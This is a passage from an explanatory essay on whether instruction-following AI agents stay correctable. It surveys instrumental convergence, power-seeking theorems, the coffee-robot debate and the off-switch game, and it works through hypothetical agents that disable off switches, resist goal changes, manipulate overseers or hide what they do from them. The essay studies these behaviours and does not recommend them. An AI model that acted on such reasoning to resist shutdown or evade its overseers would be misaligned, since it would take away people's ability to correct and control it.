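Carlsmith, who wrote on this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, adds that safe instruction-following tolerates more error than long-term goals do. He accepts that if an extremely capable agent pursues a slightly flawed vision of the future as hard as it can, the result may be worthless to people. An instruction-following agent only has to check whether each available action follows its instructions and reject those that don't. Its motives can be quite strange as long as it rejects the dangerous options it actually encounters.

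Suppose a household robot cares slightly too much about tidiness. This flaw hardly matters if the robot only decides how to carry out the next request. It might put away a cup that somebody was still using, and they would tell it to bring the cup back. The flaw would be much more serious if the robot had the power to arrange a family's life for decades according to its own idea of a good home.

Carlsmith compares this tolerance to that of image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would, especially on pictures doctored to fool them, but are reliable enough for many uses. He suggests that if much more capable systems followed instructions about as reliably as current ones do, people could safely get a lot of useful work from them, including research on making later systems safe.

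He also concedes that people will want agents to pursue long-term results, such as making money for a company over several years, and that having to obey the law makes this harder. The more strongly an agent pursues profit, the more pressure there is on its commitment to the law. It may then find a plan that follows the letter of every rule but is just as harmful as breaking them. For example, an agent that refuses to lie might mislead people with true statements.

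For this reason Carlsmith doesn't want to rely on motives alone and would also limit the harmful options open to an agent. If smarter-than-human systems have strange drives, he says, it is extremely dangerous to depend on them to turn down power. He claims that instruction-following leaves more room for error than the alternative, and probably enough for systems of intermediate ability.

### When an instruction stops helping

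The case for correction assumes that an overseer is available to give the next instruction. In *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues worked out what happens when the overseer speaks once and then leaves the agent to act alone for a while.

They imagined an expert teaching a beginner to pick mushrooms. Each mushroom has features, such as its colour and whether it has spots, and its value is the sum of the values of its features. Only the expert knows these values. There are nine kinds of mushroom, and on each turn the beginner finds three of them and picks one.

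The expert can give the beginner an instruction, which names a mushroom to pick, or a description, which gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth −2". An instruction conveys part of a policy, namely what to do whenever that mushroom is available, while a description conveys part of the reward, from which the beginner has to work out what to do.

H is the number of turns the beginner takes after hearing the expert, so it measures how much autonomy the beginner has. The expert can see the mushrooms on the first turn but not on later ones. The value of saying something is therefore

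U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future)

where U(present) is the expected value of the first pick, and U(future) is the average over all the sets of mushrooms the beginner might find later. With H = 1, only the first pick matters. With H = 10, later picks make up 90% of the total.

Sumers and colleagues first considered a listener that takes words literally. When it hears an instruction, it picks the mushroom the expert named, or picks at random if that mushroom isn't there. When it hears a description, it rules out every set of values that doesn't fit and favours the mushroom that looks best under those that remain. In simulations covering all 84 possible starting sets of mushrooms, instructions achieved the highest possible average reward for a single turn. Descriptions did better when the listener had to act alone for longer. An expert who could use either kind of statement used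 only descriptions when there were enough turns.

For example, suppose a person values a large cup at 1 point, subtracts 2 points for a chip, and cares about nothing else. Today the shelf has a large white cup (worth 1), a small cup (0) and a large chipped cup (−1). The robot earns 1 point if the person says "bring me the white cup". If the person says "chipped cups are bad", the robot avoids the chipped cup but has to guess between the other two, which earns 0.5 on average.

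From tomorrow, the white cup is in the dishwasher. The shelf has a small cup (0), a large chipped cup (−1) and a small chipped cup (−2). The instruction no longer applies, so a literal robot chooses at random and loses 1 point a day on average. The description still rules out both chipped cups, so the robot brings the small one and loses nothing. The expected totals are:

| Days the robot acts alone | "Bring me the white cup" | "Chipped cups are bad" |
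|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.5 |

A more sensible robot would work out why the person asked for the white cup. Sumers and colleagues call this a pragmatic listener, and it infers which values would have led the person to make that request. If the robot knows that colour doesn't matter, it can learn two things from the request. The person preferred the white cup to the small one, so large cups are good, and preferred it to the chipped one, so chips are bad. Tomorrow the robot will reject the small chipped cup. But it can't tell whether size makes up for a chip, so it has to guess between the other two cups and loses half a point a day on average. This is better than choosing at random but worse than hearing the description.

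In an online experiment with human participants, Sumers and colleagues found that their model predicted how speakers behave, and that the pragmatic listener could infer people's values from what they said. These inferences depend on correct assumptions about the speaker. A listener that assumes the speaker is planning for next month, when they only mean today, will infer too much from their words. The researchers reduce this risk by having the listener estimate both how far ahead the speaker is planning and what they value.

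In the cup example, the person could also correct the robot the next day by saying "the small one, then". Supporters of correction have this in mind, and it works as long as the person is there. An overseer who wants to leave the robot alone for a month has to tell it what is good and bad, and an instruction like "subtract 2 points for each chipped cup" is already part of a written objective. The more autonomy people give an agent, the more they have to return to specifying what they want, though in words instead of code, or trust the agent to infer it.

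The mushroom model is much simpler than real work. Each pick is separate, so early mistakes don't make later ones worse, and the expert knows exactly what the mushrooms are worth. The listener also always tries to act on what it hears, so the study shows how much different kinds of statement can convey to a willing agent.

### Who corrects the agent, and when

People who favour instruction-following have themselves listed many of its problems. One is that people can only correct errors they notice. Noticing is easy when a robot brings the wrong cup. It is much harder when someone asks an agent which politician to vote for, or whether a safety method will still work on a far more capable system, because there is no quick way to check the answer. An agent that tells people what they want to hear may then look just as good as one that is right.

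Another problem is deciding whose instructions count. Two people in the same house may want different things, an overseer may die or go missing, and a stranger may imitate the overseer's voice. Training an agent to obey more reliably could make this worse, because it may also become more obedient to people with no right to instruct it. Users of language models already exploit this obedience with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

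Instructions also compete with other things that developers train for. Current models learn to follow instructions, but also to refuse harmful ones and to solve hard problems. If an agent can remember its conclusions about how to balance these aims, its priorities may shift in ways that nobody chose. An instruction that worked last month might then no longer have the same effect.

It is also hard to choose which instructions an agent should put first. If it puts finishing its latest task first, it has some reason to avoid interruption. If it puts future instructions first, it has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it couldn't receive them after being shut down. Developers could give it a standing instruction to rank accepting shutdown above both, but this would again depend on the agent giving that ranking the weight they intended.

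An agent that obeys perfectly is only as safe as the person instructing it. A foolish or malicious overseer can ask for something terrible in clear language, and further instructions from the same person will not fix the problem.

### What developers are doing

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. The code's single overriding objective is that people must keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. They also may not hide their reasoning, according to Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models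 as industry weighs slowdown* (2026).

People who give an agent a task rarely say what it should do if it can only finish by breaking a rule. The draft code's rule about violations addresses this weakness by counting a task finished that way as a failure. The code also forbids the models to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out offensive cyber operations. In effect, Microsoft's standing instructions take priority over a user's requests.

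The draft is good evidence that a large developer takes the idea seriously, but not yet that the idea works. Woollacott reports that Microsoft isn't using the principles in training. It plans to revise them after a public consultation, towards the end of 2026, and to use the revised version for models from 2027. A sentence that forbids a model to resist shutdown has no effect until training makes the model act on it, which is the argument's second premise.

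Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, its family of language models. It distinguishes between Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models and the people who use them, and discusses how Claude should weigh being helpful to them against other values. Anthropic's more specific guidelines must never conflict with the constitution, and Anthropic's deeper intention is for Claude to behave safely and ethically. Following instructions is therefore one consideration among several, which offers some protection against a malicious overseer but leaves more to the model's judgment.

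Two prominent machine learning researchers have proposed more radical changes. At a summit in Delhi in early 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, because goals could give them dangerous drives. Yann LeCun rejected that premise in a post that *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that language models are unsafe because they have none and only imitate the people whose text they learned from. He wants systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails they must obey.

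LeCun's design is a way around the problem that a machine can know what we want without caring about it. If a machine can only choose actions that serve its assigned goal and respect its guardrails, we don't have to rely on training to give it the right motives. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thinks such systems would be safe by construction and compares the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation.

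But the design also brings back the difficulty that human feedback was meant to avoid. A machine that must pursue a cure for cancer and nothing else is very close to the one in Russell's example. Its safety depends on guardrails that rule out giving people tumours and every other harmful shortcut, including those its designers may not have thought of. People could state the guardrails in plain language and have a language model interpret them, but the machine's safety would then depend on the model interpreting them correctly in cases nobody had tested.

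Bengio proposes to keep an AI's understanding and remove its goals. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he was now very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals or agendas, three years after feeling desperate about the problem. He calls his proposal Scientist AI and is developing it at LawZero, an organisation he founded. Such a system could predict whether a plan would harm someone without aiming for any particular outcome. It would have no goal, such as delivering a cup, that gave it a reason to stay switched on.

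It also couldn't follow an instruction to fetch the cup. In an interview with Rob Wiblin later in 2026, Bengio acknowledged that people are demanding and building agents with goals. In the short term, he would use predictors without goals to improve the monitors companies already place around agents they don't trust.

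## What instrumental convergence claims and when it applies to an instructed agent

An agent that fetches cups has at least one goal, and people worry about what else that goal gives it reason to do. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His opening example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*, is a robot built to play chess. Omohundro wrote that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He called such behaviours drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he explained that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that an agent with more resources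 can usually achieve its goals better.

The best-known statement of instrumental convergence is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. His list includes survival, keeping the same goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't assume that a very intelligent agent will share our goals, but we may still be able to predict some of the ways it will pursue its own.

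Instrumental convergence doesn't require machines to have instincts, so Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading. Filing a tax return helps people with very different plans stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Two items on Bostrom's list are particularly important for an agent that people want to correct. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. It is also more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or it might have a final goal about which goals it should have.

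In his thesis, Bostrom infers what agents will do from what would help them. Thorstad treats these as two separate claims and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe requires.

Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving many different goals. It relies only on fairly uncontroversial facts, such as that a robot with a flat battery can't do much.

Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. This is true only if agents choose actions because those actions serve their goals, and if the benefit outweighs the harm to everything else they value. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

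Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents will pursue such things to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. Going that far requires a much stronger motive. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. An argument that establishes only the first claim, or the first two, does not establish this one.

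### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a 2019 Facebook discussion in which researchers argued about the step from the first claim to the second. LeCun and Tony Zador had written an article arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate. Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a small probability that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

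Russell gave no numbers, but adding a few makes it easier to see when his conclusion holds. Let V be the value of a delivery to the robot, and p the probability that the person switches it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it disables the person, it gets V minus a penalty c, which is whatever its objective subtracts for doing so. Disabling the person is better when V − c is greater than (1 − p)V, which simplifies to

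pV > c

In Russell's version c is 0, so any chance of being switched off is enough for the robot to try to prevent it, which is why he could call his point a simple mathematical observation. With V = 1 and p = 0.05, a penalty above 0.05 deters the robot, but with V = 100 the penalty must exceed 5. A designer therefore can't choose a safe penalty without some idea of how much the robot values its task.

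The penalty may also apply only if somebody notices what the robot did. If the probability of that is q, the robot compares pV with qc. With V = 100 and q = 0.1, c has to exceed 50.

One of LeCun's replies to Russell was that the robot loses its reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee, and people can then turn it off. This is correct in the model, because V falls to 0 after the delivery. It doesn't help before the delivery, which is when Russell's robot presses the button, and it helps much less if the job never ends. Suppose the robot brings coffee every morning, and switching it off today would prevent 1,000 future deliveries worth 1 each. Then V is 1,000, and with p = 0.05 the penalty has to exceed 50. Giving agents short tasks with a clear end is still a sensible precaution.

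He also argued that designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. In the model, a safeguard is a value of c, and a large enough value changes the robot's choice. Russell's example therefore doesn't show that every agent with a goal will attack people who might interrupt it.

But c has to cover every way of preventing the interruption. Zador, who thought killing people would almost never be the best plan, pointed out that an all-powerful robot could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. The robot would choose this option because it avoids any penalty for hurting people. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

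Making c very large causes a different problem. Suppose each trip with hot coffee has a one in a thousand chance of injuring someone, and the robot's penalty for an injury is 2,000. The expected penalty is 2 per trip, so a robot that values a delivery at 1 will never deliver hot coffee. The designer has to decide which risks are acceptable, and that decision is again part of specifying what people want.

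LeCun's third reply was that people can add new terms to the objective when they discover bad behaviour. He cited Facebook, his employer, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell thought this example supported him, since Facebook had first put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both points seem fair. Correction worked because Facebook's ranking system did nothing to prevent it, and LeCun noted that almost no AI system at the time was autonomous. A more capable coffee robot could predict that its new objective would lead to fewer deliveries. It would then compare the expected loss with c, as it does for the off switch, and might have a reason to prevent the correction.

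LeCun and Zador also suggested defences outside the robot's objective. People could physically attack a dangerous machine or build other machines to stop it. These defences lower the robot's expected reward for disabling anyone, so they work in the model whatever the robot values. They protect people less as the robot gets better at defeating them, and the defending machines need acceptable goals too.

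Summarizing the debate, Bengio concluded that the participants disagreed about whether people can handle the misalignment between a machine's values and their own. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell would not. The arithmetic supports his conclusion, because everyone in the discussion could accept pV > c and still disagree about how reliably designers will get c right.

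### Counting possible goals

Russell chose one goal for his robot. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what the best behaviour looks like across all the goals an agent might have. They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent could do from its current position, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, if the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent with only one available outcome gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose the better of two gets 2/3.

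Their result about shutdown is easiest to see with three outcomes. Imagine a robot that has to end up in one state for good. It can be shut down, or it can stay on and settle in either the kitchen or the living room. Give these outcomes the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in every possible order:

| Shutdown | Kitchen | Living room | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
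| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, although no reward function in the table includes a term for survival. This is because staying on can lead to two outcomes and shutting down leads to one. If staying on can lead to n outcomes, it is best in n/(n + 1) of cases, so with 99 outcomes it is best in 99% of cases.

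Turner and colleagues call the set of reorderings of a reward function its orbit. They proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, staying on is optimal for at least half of every reward function's orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raised this fraction to at least three-quarters in a toy example. It also suggested that dying immediately would be optimal for the video game character Pac-Man under perhaps only one reward function in a million.

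These proofs rely on strong assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Rewards depend on states, and shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. The agent behaves optimally, which in the main result about shutdown means maximizing its average reward in the very long run. Turner and colleagues accept that agents can't observe everything in most real tasks and that trained agents are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to still hold.

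They also conjecture, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. That behavior is much closer to what people fear than a preference for staying switched on.

The proofs count reward functions, but designers don't choose one at random. As Turner later argued, an agent may also learn a goal other than the reward it was trained on. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to deal with both problems by considering only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was already optimal. In the coin game, these goals include both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

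Next, they put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or stay on, and where it can't return to any state it saw in training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but if it stays on, it can return to certain other states repeatedly. If its goal makes shutdown the best choice, the reward for shutdown must therefore be higher than the rewards for those states. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states lets the agent collect the larger reward repeatedly by staying on, so staying on becomes the best choice.

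The swap doesn't change how the agent behaves in training, because none of these states occurred there. If the agent can revisit n states often enough, each goal that favours shutdown is matched by n goals that favour staying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine such states.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent has learned a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit its training, that the agent is far-sighted, and that rewards are never negative. They ask for research on how likely these assumptions are to hold. For an instructed agent, the assumption of a random choice seems the most doubtful. Its training may include thousands of requests to stop, which should make some goals much more likely than others. But it may have obeyed all of them when it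 had no means of refusing. The first situation in which it could refuse would then differ in an important way from its training, and the proof does not rule out a bad result there.

Thorstad has three objections to drawing conclusions about catastrophe from Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. The theorem may help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an agent that was trying to take over, but it gives little reason to think that an agent would try. An agent could also want to stay on to help people or save the whales.

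His second objection uses the same counting to reach a strange conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland contains ten states, it has ten of the twelve outcomes available to the robot in the table's example, so the best outcome is in Dreamland for about 83% of the possible orderings.

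If the counting predicts what agents will do, people could make most of them harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, we can't use the number of states to predict whether it will avoid shutdown either. This is a serious problem for reading the fractions as probabilities, because the fractions depend on how finely someone divides up the outcomes.

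The third objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on reorderings of that goal. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reorderings of his values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal, because he got his values from his upbringing, not from a list of reorderings. He thinks a superintelligent agent with reasonable training data could similarly learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

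This reply depends on training working reasonably well, which is part of what people disagree about. But it is right to focus on training. The theorems describe what to expect from an agent when we know almost nothing about its goal. For an agent trained to follow instructions, we need to know what that training does to its goals.

### How much follows from rationality alone

Philosophers have asked whether a weaker form of Bostrom's thesis is true of any rational agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires. Gallow asks whether, when Sia has n options, rationality makes her more likely than 1/n to choose any particular one.

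Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. But she has no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. For instance, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

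A common reply is that acquiring power would have only small downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow points out that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says this is already assuming something about the agent's desires. In the coffee model, they are assuming that c is small. Greater intelligence could make it easier for the robot to disable the person without making the robot mind doing so any less.

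Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney considers agents with random goals, and says that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose one position gives an agent everything another does, plus something extra. Whatever its goal, the agent can do at least as well from the first position, and for some goals it can do better, so it is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may give something up or take some risk to get there.

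This gives some support to the claim that survival is a means to many different goals. A robot that stays on can usually get roughly the same outcome as being switched off by doing nothing, but it can also do other things. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither option leaves open everything the other does.

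In such cases there may be no answer to which position is more powerful. Suppose an agent faces three possible outcomes. It can either rule out one, leaving an even chance of each of the others, or raise the probability of one to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. If it finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless, it should rule out the worthless one, for an expected value of 1 instead of 0.8. If it finds one outcome perfect and the other two worthless, it should raise the probability of the perfect one, for an expected value of 0.6 instead of 0.5. We can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goal.

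The difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would do better with such power than with little influence, unless it already expects a very good result or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney's argument is therefore most worrying when an agent is far more capable than anyone who might stop it. The argument supports much weaker predictions about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face many rivals.

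One agent's power in this sense also needn't reduce anyone else's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler raise a timing problem for the claim that rational agents will protect their goals. They argue that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that gives up a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because it no longer has that goal. If they are right, an agent that let people rewrite its goals wouldn't be making a mistake. The argument is harder to apply to an agent that foresees the change, because it still has its old goal while it decides what to do. Bostrom would say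 that this gives it a reason to prevent the change.

Nathan Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. On one of the two main accounts, an action promotes a goal by raising the probability of success. He argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusion.

None of these criticisms affects Russell's example, because he specified the robot's goal and situation completely. But they make it harder to generalise from that robot to agents whose goals nobody has specified. Tarsney replies that the exact probability may not matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

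### Three meanings of "do what my overseers want"

An instruction can give an agent a reason to preserve itself, even if the agent has no built-in motivation to do so. Some researchers think convergence doesn't apply to agents that get their goals from instructions. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things evolved to preserve themselves, while language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no such motivation of their own. But Russell's robot has no such motivation either, and being told to fetch the coffee still gives it a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

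Heylighen also argues that the world contains too many possibilities for any physical computer to calculate a realistic utility function, and that this prevents agents' instrumental values from converging. This is a good reason to doubt that real agents will ever be optimal in Turner and colleagues' sense. But a robot doesn't need a complete utility function to predict that it can't deliver coffee after someone has switched it off.

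Whether an instructed agent has a reason to disable a person who might stop it depends largely on L, the amount it loses if stopped. The agent has such a reason when pL > c. For Russell's robot, L equals V, because a stopped robot gets nothing. If an agent's final goal is to do what its overseers want, L depends on which of three meanings that goal has.

It might mean that the robot wants their **approval**. Such a robot may earn some approval by stopping when asked, but if the shutdown is permanent, it loses all the approval it could have earned later, so L can be large. Its main reason not to resist is that people would disapprove, and they can disapprove only of what they notice, so q matters a great deal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly predicts that power-seeking agents with misaligned goals would behave as people prefer only as long as they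 expected supervisors to penalise them otherwise. A robot that wants approval also has a reason to control what people see, or to spend its time with whoever is easiest to please.

A second possibility is that the robot wants people's **instructions carried out**. Suppose someone asks for coffee, worth 100 to the robot, and then says "stop". If the robot gets the full 100 for obeying whichever instruction is latest, it loses nothing by stopping, so L is 0 and it has no reason to disable anyone even if c is also 0. People seem to have this version in mind when they say that "stop" is just another instruction.

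But slightly different goals fit the same description. A robot that puts its current task or future instructions ahead of "stop" still loses something when people shut it down. If it wants to carry out as many instructions as possible, it would also gain by persuading people to ask for easy things. If it values stopping on request more than finishing its task, L is negative and the robot has a reason to provoke people into stopping it.

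Even L = 0 falls slightly short of what an overseer wants, because a robot that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to protect people's ability to stop it. For example, it might block the off switch if the switch is on its shortest route to the kitchen.

The robot also keeps its other instrumental goals. It still has a reason to charge its battery, learn where the cups are and keep the path clear. An overseer would welcome all of these within limits, so convergence by itself is no objection to an instructed agent. The problem arises when the overseer would reject a means that helps the robot carry out the instruction. Whether the robot avoids that means depends on how much weight the rejection has in its goal.

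Finally, the robot might **want what the person wants**, such as for them to be healthy and content. Its obedience then depends on its own judgment. If it is certain that coffee would do the person good, the instruction to stop looks like a mistake to it, and L is the benefit the person would miss. The robot also has a reason to gain resources and influence, because it could use them to help.

Clark considers an agent whose goal is human welfare. It can't achieve that goal by destroying humanity, but it could still keep people from ever using their power to override it, perhaps by making itself indispensable or by influencing the few people in charge. Suppose its goal gives equal weight to the welfare of eight million people, and eight of them can override it. Even if controlling those eight destroyed all of their welfare, the agent would lose only a millionth of the total, and it might expect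 to gain much more by continuing uninterrupted.

This assumes that welfare is all people want. Most people also want a say in what happens to them, and many would object to a machine that secretly managed their leaders for their own good. An agent that wanted everything people want would weigh these objections against the plan's benefits. Clark also concedes that showing an incentive's direction but not its strength doesn't amount to a prediction.

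Clark's argument applies only to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, either about the goal or about its mistakes in pursuing it. An agent that is unsure what people want can learn from being told to stop. If people's corrections are reliable enough, the agent does better by leaving them able to interrupt it. The off-switch game is a model of this situation.

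## Whether deference to overseers removes the reason to resist them

When a person reaches for its off switch, an agent that is unsure what people want can infer that its plan was probably bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this information is valuable enough that the agent does better by leaving the switch alone. The model is an assistance game, in which a machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences. The machine doesn't know these preferences at first and has to infer them from what the person does. Russell, a co-author, has long promoted this approach as a replacement for fixed objectives.

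### Waiting for a person to decide

Suppose a robot plans to clear some old papers off a desk. Let u be the plan's value to the desk's owner. The robot doesn't know u but has beliefs about it, and it has three options. It can carry out the plan without giving the owner a chance to intervene. It can announce the plan and wait for the owner to either permit it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has value 0.

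Carrying out the plan at once is worth E[u], the average of u over the robot's beliefs. A rational person who knows u permits the plan when u is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(u, 0)]

Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as both u and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[u] and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks u could be positive or negative.

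Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth 10, and a 10% chance that the person needs them, in which case it is worth −20. Clearing them at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits, the person will stop it if they need the papers, so waiting has a higher expected value, 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though the robot is fairly confident that the papers are rubbish.

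This depends on the person's decision being connected to u. If lightning might hit the switch, the robot gains nothing by waiting to see whether it does, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

People's decisions fall somewhere between perfect judgment and lightning. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

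0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This drops below 7 when e is more than 2/11, or about 18%. Beyond that point, the robot does better for the person, by its own estimate, if it ignores them. The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it overrides the person |
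|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

At 100% the threshold is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result that a robot certain of u has reason to wait only for a person who never makes a mistake.

The robot's reason to override people is that they sometimes stop plans it believes are good. If the person sometimes permits a bad plan but never stops a good one, waiting is worth 9 − 2e, which is never less than 7. A nervous overseer who often stops the robot is therefore more likely to lose control of it than a careless one.

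Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic pattern of mistakes, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's beliefs about u follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × s − |μ| × c

where s measures how much more likely the person is to permit a plan when it is slightly better, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A robot that is very uncertain and has a discerning overseer should wait. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's choice says little about whether it is doing it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends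 on only five statistics.

A robot with no idea what people want can't pick a plan worth proposing, so designers can't make a robot both safe and useful just by making it extremely uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding more uncertainty strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from.

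### When the agent has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can find out about u only from what the person does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide what to do. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have developed this possibility into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference.

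Suppose the robot can disable its switch, watch the person for a week, and learn with certainty whether they need the papers. It will then clear them only if they are rubbish, so this option is worth 9, compared with 8.45 for waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time. If watching doesn't reduce that value, the robot prefers to disable the switch whenever the person's error rate, e, is above zero.

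Even without perfect information, a robot that defers to this person when it is 90% confident will override them when it is 99% confident. A capable agent can foresee that it will become more confident, which gives it a reason now to protect itself from shutdown.

If the robot correctly estimates a 99% chance that its plan is good, a person who is wrong 5% of the time is better off when the robot ignores them. But suppose the robot is 99% confident about plans of which only half are good. Acting at once is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, while waiting for the same person would be worth 4.25. The robot's calculation still gives it a reason to disable the off switch, even though this is when people most need one.

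Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an agent that is convinced people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns that people's favourite colour is red, their corrections are no longer useful to it. Russell and Yudkowsky both replied to the article, which includes their exchange.

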